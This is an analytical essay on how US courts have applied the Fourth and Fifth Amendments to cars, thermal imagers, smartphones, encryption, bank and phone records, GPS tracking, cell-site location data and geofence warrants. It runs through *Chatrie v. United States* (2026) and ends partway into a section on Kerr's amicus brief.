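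*California v. Carney* (1985) concerned a motor home in a San Diego car park. A youth had told federal drug agents that Charles Carney gave him marijuana there in return for sex, and an agent went in without a warrant. The California Supreme Court thought people expect about as much privacy in a motor home as in a house. The US Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that mobility had perhaps been the original justification for the exception, but that it now also rested on people expecting less privacy in vehicles, because the state licenses, inspects and regularly stops them. Kerr finds this reasoning circular, since the exception itself is part of why the police can search cars so freely. Burger left open whether the exception would cover a motor home raised on blocks or connected to utilities.

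By the 1980s police who had grounds to search a whole car could open any bag in it, but police who suspected only the bag had to hold it and get a warrant. In 1987 officers in Santa Ana, California, watched Charles Acevedo leave a flat that they knew held marijuana, put a full paper bag in the trunk of his car and drive off. They stopped him and opened the bag. The Supreme Court upheld the search 6–3 in *California v. Acevedo* (1991), holding that police may open a container in a car without a warrant whenever they have probable cause to think it holds evidence. Justice Harry Blackmun argued that the old distinction protected little, because officers who wanted to open a bag had an incentive to search the rest of the car first. He added that looking into a paper bag was a smaller intrusion than slashing a car's upholstery, which the Court had accepted in *Carroll*. If the officers had stopped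 Acevedo on the pavement, they could have seized the bag but would ordinarily have needed a warrant, or grounds to arrest him, before opening it.

An officer may stop a driver for going one mile an hour over the speed limit and, with probable cause to search, may break open a locked trunk and go through the belongings of passengers whom nobody suspects. Slobogin doubts that these rules recreate any older balance, since people live more of their private lives in cars than they did in wagons, and more still in motor homes.

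In 2018 the Supreme Court limited the automobile exception to the warrant requirement. A Virginia officer, David Rhodes, was looking for a stolen motorcycle and found photographs on Ryan Collins's Facebook profile that showed it parked in the driveway of a house. He walked up the driveway without a warrant, lifted a tarpaulin and checked the identification number. In *Collins v. Virginia*, eight justices held that the exception covers the vehicle but does not let police enter a home, or the land immediately around it, to reach one. Justice Alito dissented.

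*Collins* stopped the exception from spreading to houses, but the Court has not tightened it on the road, even though the original reason for it has weakened. Federal judges can now issue warrants by telephone or email, so a roadside officer can often reach one, which Cronenwett could not do.

### The thermal imager

According to the Court's account in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, came to suspect in 1991 that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home, one unit of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Growing marijuana indoors usually takes powerful lamps, so on 16 January 1992 agents pointed a thermal imager at the building from the street to look for heat. It showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. A judge relied partly on that reading to issue a search warrant, and the search confirmed that Kyllo was growing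 marijuana.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Kyllo nine years later. Scalia, a conservative, wrote for a majority that included the liberals Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer. He conceded that this imager was crude, but he wanted a rule that would also cover devices that could see through walls. Under his rule, the police conduct a search when they use technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

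Justice John Paul Stevens argued in his dissent that the imager had measured heat on the outside of the building, and that the agents had merely drawn an inference about the inside. He accepted that courts should guard against invasive technology, but he thought the majority was ruling on devices that did not yet exist.

Scalia also attached a condition. His rule applied "at least" where the technology was "not in general public use". Such a condition rests on the idea that officers may look at a house as any passer-by may, with the same ordinary tools. But it makes the protection of the home depend on which devices are in common use. Suppose the police point the same model of imager at the same house twice, twenty years apart. The first time, only laboratories, armies and police forces own one, so the scan is a search and needs a warrant. By the second, hardware shops sell it to homeowners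 looking for draughts. The police may then be free to scan every house in the street without any grounds for suspicion, even though a scan reveals exactly what it would have before and the residents have done nothing to give up their privacy.

Stevens objected in his dissent that the threat to privacy grows as such equipment spreads, while the protection the rule gives shrinks. The condition also fits badly with Scalia's aim of preserving the privacy of 1791, when nobody could measure the heat of a wall from the street, however many people can do so today. Slobogin notes that the same principle lets police use flashlights and binoculars to see into homes in ways no colonial officer could.

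Scalia left two questions open that determine how much the condition weakens the rule. He did not say how common a device must be, and by writing "at least" he left room for a later court to require a warrant even for a common one. Until a court does, residents cannot know when their protection ends, and it can end without any change in the law. Companies already sell thermal cameras that plug into a phone.

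### The smartphone

On 22 August 2009 police in San Diego stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags. They found that his licence was suspended, impounded the car and discovered two loaded guns in it. They arrested him and searched his smartphone without a warrant. A detective found photographs of Riley in front of a car that the police linked to a gang shooting. The shooting had happened twenty days before the stop, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. A jury convicted Riley of taking part in it.

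The police had relied on an old rule that officers may search whatever an arrested person is carrying. The Supreme Court had justified the rule by the danger that the person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), it let officers rely on the rule in every lawful arrest, even when neither danger was likely. The officer in that case had found heroin in a crumpled cigarette packet. If a phone was like any other object in a pocket, Riley had no grounds to challenge the search of his phone.

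In *Riley v. California* (2014), all nine justices held that police generally need a warrant to search the data on the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that data cannot injure an officer and that a suspect cannot delete it once an officer is holding the phone. Officers may check the phone itself for a hidden razor blade. The government warned that an accomplice might erase the data remotely, and Roberts answered that officers could switch the phone off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. Police may still search without a warrant in an emergency, for instance to find an abducted child.

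The quantity of information on a phone weighed on the other side. Roberts described phones as small computers that happen to make calls, where people keep years of messages, photographs and web searches. He wrote that officers should "get a warrant" before searching one.

Two things helped a Court that had split 5–4 over a thermal imager agree about smartphones. The justices did not have to choose a baseline, because each one led to the same answer. In 1791 or in 1980, an officer who emptied a suspect's pockets might have found a wallet and a letter, but not a lifetime of correspondence. The justices also did not have to overrule anything, because they could leave *Robinson* in place for cigarette packets and decline to extend it to phones.

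*Riley* also placed little burden on the police. Officers who have arrested someone often already have probable cause and possession of the phone, so getting a warrant means a delay and some paperwork. The burden in *Kyllo* was heavier. Agents wanted the thermal imager to help establish probable cause, but the ruling required probable cause before they could use it, so they could not use it when they most needed it. Even Alito, who wrote separately in *Riley* and thought legislatures were better placed to set such rules, agreed that the police needed a warrant until a legislature acted.

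### Encryption, where no correction came

The government had also told the justices that if a phone locked itself, encryption could make its data almost unreadable to anyone without the key. Roberts saw little reason to think this problem was common. Less than three months later, Apple announced that it could no longer bypass the owner's passcode on phones running its new software, even for police with a warrant.

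Encryption leaves the state with less power than it had before. Suspects could always lock papers in a safe, but officers with a warrant could drill it open. They may be unable to get past good encryption at all. Like the car, encryption helps suspects, so under Kerr's theory we would expect courts to loosen the rules in response, but they have not settled on a way to do so.

The best-known attempt followed an attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, when a married couple killed fourteen people. The FBI had a warrant for an iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work, and the county that owned the phone had consented to a search. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection, under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue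 orders to support their other orders. Apple refused, arguing that the act gave courts no such power and that software which opened one phone could open others. Two weeks after the order, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case. In March, a day before the California hearing, the government said that an outside party had shown it another way to unlock the phone. It then opened the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

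Police can instead try to make the suspect unlock the phone, but the Fifth Amendment limits this. It provides that nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". Courts read this to cover testimony, meaning acts that reveal what is in a person's mind. Stevens once distinguished surrendering the key to a safe, which the state can demand, from revealing the combination, which it cannot (Law Journal Newsletters, 2021).

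Most courts have treated a passcode like the combination to a safe. Prosecutors respond with an exception from *Fisher v. United States* (1976). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Catch Me If You Scan*, the Supreme Court held in that case that taxpayers could not withhold documents that the government already knew existed and were in their possession. The documents' existence was a "foregone conclusion", so handing them over gave the state no new information.

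Courts disagree about whether this exception covers passcodes at all, and those that apply it disagree about what the state must already know. Some require the state to show only that the suspect knows the passcode, which it can nearly always do because people know how to open their own phones. Others require it to show that it knows which files are on the phone, which it usually cannot do. Law Journal Newsletters criticises the more lenient test for reaching almost everyone who owns a phone.

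The supreme courts of New Jersey (in 2020) and Illinois (in 2023) let judges compel passcodes. Those of Pennsylvania (in 2019) and Indiana (in 2020) ruled for the suspect. In December 2023, Utah's high court sided with Alfonso Valdez, after prosecutors had used his refusal to give police his passcode against him at trial. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described the split among state courts in its *Sneed v. Illinois* brief (2023). In *UT v. Valdez Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), Utah asked the Court to decide whether a passcode is testimony and whether the exception applies. Seventeen other states supported the petition.

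Courts have also disagreed about phones that unlock with a fingerprint or face. *Opening Pandora's Phone* (Ormsbee, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of Americans unlock their devices with their faces. In 2024, a federal appeals court in California held that police could press a man's thumb to his phone because this required no thought from him. In January 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Fifth Amendment protected a man whom agents had ordered to unlock his phone. Ormsbee, writing two months later, expected the Supreme Court to settle the question eventually. Until then, whether a suspect can refuse to unlock a phone may depend on the state.

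Courts have not adjusted partly because the Fifth Amendment has no word like the Fourth Amendment's "unreasonable," which judges can read more strictly or more loosely as facts change. Judges may also doubt that the state has lost much overall, since a phone that the police cannot open still leaves records with phone companies and app makers. In San Bernardino, the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help.

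### What made the three rulings quick

| | *Carroll* | *Kyllo* | *Riley* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | December 1921 | January 1992 | August 2009 |
| Ruling | March 1925 | June 2001 | June 2014 |
| Interval | 3 years, 2 months | 9 years, 5 months | 4 years, 10 months |
| Vote | 7–2 | 5–4 | 9–0 |
| Effect on the police | Fewer limits | More limits | More limits |

These intervals measure how long one case took to reach a ruling. The state first used each tool earlier, so the time from first use to first ruling was longer. Even so, that time was far shorter for all three technologies than the four decades between *Olmstead* and *Katz*.

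Each dispute concerned a physical thing the defendant owned or was carrying. Nobody had to ask, as Taft did about telephone wires, whether the Fourth Amendment protected a car, a house or a phone at all. Each defendant also found out about the search. Carroll and Riley were present when officers stopped them, and prosecutors had to produce the bottles and the photographs. Kyllo could not have noticed the imager, but he could object to it because the agents had put the reading in their warrant application. Had they left it out, as the detective in Randal Reid's case left out the facial recognition software, Kyllo might have had nothing to challenge.

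Unlike most targets of the FBI's intelligence wiretaps, all three men also faced prosecutors who used the evidence against them, so each had a conviction to challenge.

These conditions help to explain why a ruling comes soon, but the ruling may not restore the limit on state power. Roy Olmstead also knew what agents had done and had good reason to object, and he lost. The conditions do not guarantee a ruling from the top court either. A suspect who refuses to give up a passcode holds a physical phone, knows what the police want and can object on the spot, yet the top court has left lower courts to disagree for years.

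## Bank, phone and location records, 1976 to 2018

A person who refuses to give up a passcode knows that the police want to see the phone, but the police can get bank or phone records from the company, and the customer may not find out until the trial. Between 1976 and 2018 the Supreme Court treated such records as outside the Fourth Amendment. The rule comes from two criminal cases, one about untaxed whiskey and one about a robbery.

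### Miller and Smith

In January 1973 a fire broke out in a warehouse that Mitch Miller rented in Georgia, and firemen found a 7,500-gallon still and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Two weeks later federal agents took subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence, to Miller's two banks. A prosecutor can issue a subpoena without probable cause or a judge's approval, though the recipient may ask a court to cancel it. The banks did not object or tell Miller, and they let the agents copy his cheques, deposit slips and statements. Prosecutors used the cheques to show that he had rented a truck and bought sheet metal and pipe.

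In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that they were the banks' business records, not Miller's private papers. He added that Miller had given the information voluntarily, and that a depositor who reveals his affairs to someone else "takes the risk" that the other person will tell the government. Powell drew this idea from cases in which a suspect had confided in an acquaintance who was working for the police.

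Unlike an acquaintance who repeats a confidence, a bank was under state orders to keep records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 imposed this duty to help criminal and tax investigators. Justice Powell acknowledged that not all banks had kept such records before the act and that the practice had been declining. Miller argued that the government could not require a bank to keep a record and then obtain it by subpoena. Powell replied that the act merely kept a long-established investigative technique effective. He did not ask how much agents could have learned from a bank that had stopped keeping copies, as a court trying to restore the earlier baseline would.

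In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her. During one call he told her to step onto her porch, and she saw a car drive slowly past that she had noticed near the robbery. Police traced the car to Michael Lee Smith. Without getting a warrant, they had the phone company install a pen register at its office, which recorded the numbers Smith dialled but no sound. It recorded a call to McDonough the same day, which helped the police get a warrant to search his home.

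Five of the eight justices who took part in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) found no search. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that callers know the phone company needs their numbers and can record them, since long-distance calls appear on their bills. The company's switching equipment, he wrote, had replaced the operator to whom callers once spoke the number. Smith argued that the company did not usually record local calls such as his. Blackmun replied that letting constitutional protection vary with a company's billing practices would make "a crazy quilt of the Fourth Amendment".

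Potter Stewart, who had written *Katz* and joined the majority in *Miller*, dissented. He wrote that the company's equipment carries a caller's words as well as the numbers and could record both, yet *Katz* protected the words. Thurgood Marshall objected that people cannot choose to accept a risk they have no realistic way to avoid. He also thought Blackmun's reasoning would let the government shrink the amendment just by announcing a search. If officials declared that they would open a sample of the mail, everyone who posted a letter afterwards would have assumed the risk.

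*Miller* and *Smith* are the basis of the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine had little effect on a household that kept its letters, photographs and diary in a desk. As people moved these things onto company servers, the same rule came to cover more of their lives. By 2018 police were subpoenaing credit card statements, hotel bookings, employment files and utility records. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that, taken literally, *Smith* and *Miller* would also let the government demand a person's emails from Google and DNA from the testing company 23andMe without a warrant. He doubted that most judges would accept this.

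In *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009), Kerr argued that without the doctrine, criminals could use companies to do out of sight what they once had to do in public. His argument is convincing when a record replaces an act that an officer could have watched, such as a trip to pay an accomplice. It is much less convincing for a diary stored on a server, because no officer could have read the paper version without a warrant.

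### What Congress did

Congress responded to *Miller* about two and a half years later. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 requires federal agencies to use a formal legal demand for a customer's bank records and to have reason to believe the records are relevant to a legitimate inquiry. The agency must ordinarily notify the customer, who can ask a court to block the request. But the act does not bind state or local police, judges can postpone the notice, and a violation does not keep the evidence out of a trial. The act also exempts most grand jury subpoenas, the kind the agents used for Miller's records, so it would not have protected him even if Congress had passed it before 1973.

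Congress responded to *Smith* seven years later, in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Police now need a court order to use a pen register, but the judge must grant it if an official certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation. Another part of the law, the Stored Communications Act, covers what phone and internet companies hold for their customers. It required a warrant for emails stored for 180 days or less. For older ones a subpoena or a court order could be enough, because in 1986 storage was expensive and a message left on a server for half a year looked abandoned. By the 2000s people were keeping emails for decades. In 2010 a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Warshak*, that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails whatever their age.

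Congress raised the standard for other customer records in 1994. To get a court order for them, the government must offer specific facts that give "reasonable grounds" to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. This standard is higher than the one for a subpoena and much lower than probable cause. It applied to phone companies' location records, and until 2018 police could get months of them with such an order.

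### From the beeper to the GPS tracker

Police could also track a suspect directly. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform that they expected a drug maker to buy. They followed the buyer's car from Minneapolis to a cabin in Wisconsin, using the beeper's signal and some help from the air. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have watched the car and the beeper only helped officers see what was already visible. The Court relied on *Smith*, reasoning that the driver had "voluntarily conveyed" his route to anyone who cared to look.

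The defence had warned that this logic would allow the police to track any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if such dragnets ever became possible. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that police do need a warrant to monitor a beeper inside a house.

Officers using a beeper had to stay close enough to pick up its signal, while a GPS tracker reports its position to a computer. In 2005 investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. They obtained a warrant to attach a tracker to his wife's Jeep, in Washington and within ten days. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so the government had to defend the tracking as if it had no warrant. Over 28 days the device produced more than 2,000 pages of data.

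In *United States v. Jones* (2012), Scalia's majority opinion rested on the fact that agents had physically attached a device to private property. That reasoning did not cover tracking through a phone or through a device built into a car at the factory. Prosecutors retried Jones, this time using location records from his phone company, which the trial judge admitted under the good-faith exception. The jury could not agree, and Jones eventually pleaded guilty.

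### The mosaic theory

The appeals court that ruled for Jones in 2010 had used a different argument, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. It holds that a series of observations can amount to a search even if no single one does. The judges reasoned that a month of someone's journeys is not really public, because a passer-by may see one of them but the chance that any stranger will see them all is close to nil. They added that the journeys reveal more together than separately. An observer learns little from a visit to a gynaecologist, but can infer more if the same person visits a baby shop some weeks later. The government had long made much the same argument when it refused to release harmless-looking scraps of intelligence, on the ground that an enemy could piece them together.

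In *Jones*, five justices accepted the core of the mosaic theory in separate opinions, though none used the name. Alito wrote that long-term GPS tracking intrudes on expectations of privacy "in investigations of most offenses". Long-term tracking was once rare because it was expensive, so the mosaic theory, if it works, restores a limit that judges had never needed to write down.

The mosaic theory is harder to apply. A court has to decide how many days of tracking make a search, whether to count a week of GPS data together with a month of camera footage, and whether to exclude all the data or only what the police collected after the tracking became a search. An officer who starts tracking on Monday may not be able to tell on Thursday whether it is still lawful. Scalia asked why four weeks was obviously too long, and what a court should do about two days of tracking a suspected dealer in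 stolen electronics. Kerr, whose own theory favours restoring the old balance, argued in 2012 that courts should reject the mosaic theory for reasons like these.

### Carpenter

In 2011 police arrested four men over robberies of electronics and phone shops around Detroit. One confessed that the gang had robbed nine shops in Michigan and Ohio over four months, and he gave the FBI some of his accomplices' phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained court orders under the Stored Communications Act for the phone records of several suspects, including Timothy Carpenter.

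A mobile phone connects to a nearby antenna several times a minute, even when its owner is not using it, and the phone company logs the time and antenna for connections. One company supplied 127 days of Carpenter's records, covering the start and end of his calls, and another supplied two days. Together the records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. Each point placed his phone within a wedge-shaped area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. An FBI agent used the points to draw maps that put the phone near four of the robberies. Seven accomplices also testified against Carpenter, and the court sentenced him to more than 100 years in prison.

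Every federal appeals court that had considered such records had ruled for the government, as Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out. The Supreme Court reversed by 5–4 in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Roberts, joined by the four liberal justices, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". He then had to explain why the third-party doctrine did not defeat it. Near the end of his opinion he named the qualities of the records that mattered:

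- They are deeply revealing. A phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' surgeries and political offices, so tracking it is like fitting the owner with an ankle monitor.
- They have great depth and breadth. Companies kept them for up to five years, about all 400 million devices in the country, so police could follow a person backwards in time before they had any suspicion.
- Their collection is inescapable and automatic. People need a phone to take part in modern life, and a phone creates the records merely by being on.

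Roberts also stressed that the data cost the police almost nothing. When the government objected that the locations were imprecise, he answered that prosecutors had thought them precise enough to use in their closing argument, and that the rule had to account for future improvements in the technology. Police would therefore generally need a warrant, except in emergencies such as a bomb threat or a child abduction. He ended by citing Brandeis's 1928 dissent in *Olmstead*.

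The decision left *Smith* and *Miller* in force. Roberts said that it did not cover live tracking, security cameras, national security, other business records that might happen to reveal location, or "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to an antenna during a given period. In a footnote he held that obtaining seven days of records, the period requested in one of the case's two orders, was a search, and declined to say whether fewer days would be. The Court answered that question in June 2026, holding in *Chatrie v. United States* that even a short period of phone location data is protected.

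### The four dissents

Kennedy, joined by Thomas and Alito, thought the majority was wrong to distinguish location records from bank and phone records. Carpenter neither owned nor controlled the location records, and they placed him only within an area of a dozen to several hundred city blocks. Kennedy argued that credit card and phone records reveal more, such as whether someone has seen a psychiatrist or given money to a church. Banks also keep financial records for years and can produce them cheaply, and most people cannot live without a bank account. He cited Kerr's 2011 article to argue that phones help criminals as well as police, so judges cannot easily tell which way the balance has moved. He would have deferred to the standard that Congress set in 1994.

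Roberts's opinion is weakest where it distinguishes location records from bank records. He called location records a "qualitatively different category", but card payments share each quality he named to some degree. Gorsuch asked why a person's location is so much more sensitive than their calls or purchases, and wrote, "I do not know and the Court does not say." The simplest explanation is that five justices wanted to stop the third-party doctrine from growing without overruling the cases that created it.

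Alito argued that a subpoena has never required probable cause, because the recipient looks for the documents and can object before handing them over. He predicted that the Court would have to either extend *Carpenter* to all sensitive records or spend years inventing exceptions. He had favoured limits on GPS tracking in *Jones*, but in that case the officers did the tracking themselves. Roberts replied that if a subpoena always avoided the warrant requirement, police could use one to get private letters or the contents of a phone.

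Thomas and Gorsuch both wanted to abandon the *Katz* test, though Gorsuch's reasons were more favourable to Carpenter. He rejected the third-party doctrine more firmly than the majority did, comparing it to a rule that "the king always wins", whose only merit is clarity. He would have asked whether the data belonged to the customer, as a car still belongs to the driver who gives a valet the keys. Carpenter's lawyers had not properly raised this argument, so Gorsuch dissented. At least six of the nine justices therefore doubted that handing data to a company should end a person's protection.

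Peikoff (2026), in *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*, argues that Gorsuch's property test would be more predictable, because a court can ask whose property the police searched, whatever the technology. But companies write the contracts that help determine who owns the data. Google's terms called a user's location history "your information", while phone companies treated the records in *Carpenter* as their own. A property test might therefore protect people least where companies wrote the terms in their own favor.

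### What lower courts made of it

Legal scholars disagreed about how much *Carpenter* had changed. In *The Many Revolutions of Carpenter*, Ohm read Roberts's list of qualities as a three-part test that courts could apply to other kinds of data. Tokson, the critic of Kerr's theory, hand-coded all 857 federal and state judgments that applied the decision between June 2018 and the end of March 2021. Tokson (2021) summarised the results in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*, and the *Harvard Law Review* published the full study the next year as *The Aftermath of Carpenter*.

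In 217 of the judgments the court decided whether a search had taken place, and 129 of these discussed at least one of the qualities Roberts had mentioned. Tokson recorded which qualities the judges used and whether each accompanied a ruling for or against the defendant.

| Factor | Decisions that discussed it | Relation to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 116 | Strong |
| How revealing the data are | 93 | Strong |
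| Automatic or voluntary disclosure | 61 | Significant; counted against the defendant in 82.6% |
| Low cost of the surveillance | Few | Usually influential when discussed |
| Whether people can avoid the technology | Few | Usually influential when discussed |
| Number of people affected | Very few | Almost none |

In *United States v. Trice*, for example, police hid a camera near a suspect's apartment door and recorded four short clips in six hours. The appeals court compared this with the 127 days of location records in *Carpenter* and held that the recording was not a search.

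The table shows the reasons judges wrote down, which may differ from their actual reasons. Tokson found that they often discussed the factors that supported their conclusion and left out the rest, which would make the correlations overstate the factors' influence. Even so, the courts' neglect of the number of people affected is significant. Roberts had worried that the new tracking power "runs against everyone", but several courts openly rejected this as a factor. A criminal court has one defendant in front of it, and the millions of other people in the database are not parties to the case.

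Tokson also questions the voluntariness factor. Dating apps and smart home devices are optional in theory, but they collect some of the most intimate data. A rule that protects only data from unavoidable technology would treat people unequally, since a disabled person may depend on a device that others can do without.

He found little open resistance to the ruling. In 29 of the 217 decisions (13.4%), judges applied a strong version of the third-party doctrine that was hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*, and that share fell over time.

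The good-faith exception did far more to limit the ruling's effect. Tokson counted 399 decisions that applied *Carpenter* in substance to a search question. In 144 of them, or 36.1%, the court admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds without deciding whether there had been a search. The share of defendants who lost because of the exception is probably higher, because the figure leaves out cases in which a court found an illegal search but still admitted the evidence. Most of the 144 involved the practice that *Carpenter* had declared unconstitutional, and courts were still deciding about 30% of cases on this ground in 2020 and 2021. Tokson expected hundreds of people to stay convicted on evidence from such searches.

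The Stored Communications Act made this outcome likely. Since 1987 the good-faith exception has covered police who rely on a statute that a court later finds unconstitutional. The low standard Congress wrote in 1994 let agents take the records without a warrant, and courts later excused the searches because the agents had relied on it. Tokson warns that police have a reason to try new kinds of surveillance under old, general statutes, since they can keep the convictions even if they lose the constitutional argument. The share of good-faith cases should shrink as courts finish dealing with searches made before 2018, but the same sequence can begin again with the next technology.

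Carpenter's own case ended this way. In 2019 the appeals court upheld his convictions because the FBI had relied on the Stored Communications Act. In 2023 it upheld his sentence of more than 100 years, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

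## Geofence warrants and license-plate cameras, 2016 to 2026

In *Carpenter*, the police knew whose phone they wanted to track. Police use a geofence warrant when they have a crime scene but no suspect. They draw a boundary around the scene on a map, and a judge orders a company to disclose which phones were inside it at the time. Most of the people whose records the company discloses have nothing to do with the crime.

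Police sent most of these warrants to Google. Its Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the owner was not using the phone. It could place a phone within about 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had turned the service on, and Google kept all their records in one database. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber also received some, but Google is the only company known to have answered.

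### Nineteen phones in Midlothian

On 20 May 2019 a man walked into a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000, pulled a gun and left on foot with $195,000. Security footage showed him coming from beside a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. Police learned nothing more for three weeks. On 14 June they asked a Virginia magistrate for a geofence warrant covering the area within 150 metres of the credit union, which included the church.

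The warrant followed a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

1. Google would list every phone inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, without names.
2. Officers would narrow the list, and Google would show where the remaining phones had gone over two hours, inside the circle or anywhere else.
3. Officers would narrow the list again, and Google would name the owners of the phones still on it.

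The initial list had nineteen phones. Police asked for the wider data and the account details on all nineteen, and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. The two-hour tracks of three of those nine phones showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Google then named three people. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it. Investigators later obtained a confession and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller.

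Chatrie asked the trial judge to suppress the evidence. In 2022 the judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. In 2024 a divided panel ruled that no search had taken place because he had voluntarily given Google the two hours of data. The full court reheard the case in 2025, split 7–7 on whether there had been a search, and upheld the trial court's judgment in a single sentence.

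### Kagan's opinion

The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons.

Kagan treated the case as an easy extension of *Carpenter*, finding Google's records more intrusive than a phone company's on the qualities that had mattered there. Google's records located Chatrie to within 20 metres about 720 times a day, while the phone company's records placed Carpenter in an area of up to four square miles 101 times a day. Google's customers also used the records themselves, to recall a restaurant or the length of a walk. Kagan compared the records to emails and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them.

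The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. *Carpenter* had left room for this argument by ruling only on seven days or more. Kagan replied that even a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer. More importantly, the police were choosing their two hours from a complete record after the event, so the short window was convenient for them and did not really limit their power. She also doubted that anyone could administer a warrant-free period. If officers could take six hours without a warrant, she asked, could they take 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30?

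At oral argument the government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this concession defeated the government's argument, because officers cannot know in advance where the data will show a person has been, so whether they need a warrant cannot depend on what they find.

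The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, whereas nobody can use a mobile phone without creating the records in *Carpenter*. Only about a third of Google account holders had enabled the service. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might get the data. Kagan also found no workable way to decide how popular a feature must be before using it stops being a choice. The government's lawyer had said the case would be "much closer" if 80% of users had turned Location History on.

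Kagan's broadest point was that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photograph, requires opting in, so people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The holding covers only location records, but this reasoning would apply to much of the other data people keep with technology companies. A commentary for practitioners, NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

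Kagan described the practice Kerr's term refers to, though she did not use the term. She quoted Scalia's aim in *Kyllo* of preserving the privacy that existed in 1791, and wrote that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably expected to keep from the government.

### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Gorsuch would have asked whether the police had searched one of Chatrie's "effects", which he read, based on eighteenth-century usage, to cover nearly all personal property. Chatrie could view, edit, export and delete the records, and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised access. Virginia law defines computer data as property and makes some unauthorised copying of it a crime. Gorsuch considered these ordinary marks of ownership. He had complained in *Carpenter* that the defendant's lawyers neglected this argument, and Chatrie's lawyers had put it at the front of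 their brief.

Gorsuch also asked the majority two questions that Kagan did not fully answer. An officer may follow a man through town for two hours without a warrant, so why does learning the same route from Google violate his privacy? And why did Chatrie not "truly share" his location when a bank's customer does share his payments? A partial answer to the first is that officers have to choose whom to follow, while Google's database had already recorded everyone who had Location History on. Gorsuch had asked Roberts the bank question in 2018, and *Chatrie* makes it harder to answer, because people can hardly avoid paying by card but could leave Location History off.

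Alito, in dissent, compared Google to a travel agency that plans a client's road trips and, by agreement, keeps a detailed record of them for its own business. A grand jury could subpoena that record, and for most of American history the client could not have objected. Alito accepted that *Carpenter* had changed this rule for long and unavoidable tracking, but he argued that the tracking here was short, voluntary and centred on a public place. He predicted that the Court would now face the same argument over Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and that it would not be able to keep its ruling limited to location data.

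He also argued that the Court should not have taken the case, because Google had already changed its system so that this kind of warrant no longer worked, and Chatrie was almost certain to lose under the good-faith exception anyway. Thomas joined this part of the dissent. Kagan replied that when the Court created the exception in 1984, it encouraged courts to settle the constitutional question first when that would guide officers. If courts always applied the exception without settling that question, as they did in more than a third of the *Carpenter* decisions that Tokson counted, they might never say whether a new practice is lawful.

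Barrett joined much of Alito's reasoning and added one paragraph of her own. She accepted *Carpenter* and agreed with the Court's decision to take the case, but she thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

### Kerr's brief

Kerr had urged the opposite result in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026). He was not a party to the case but supported the government, arguing that the police had probably not conducted a search.

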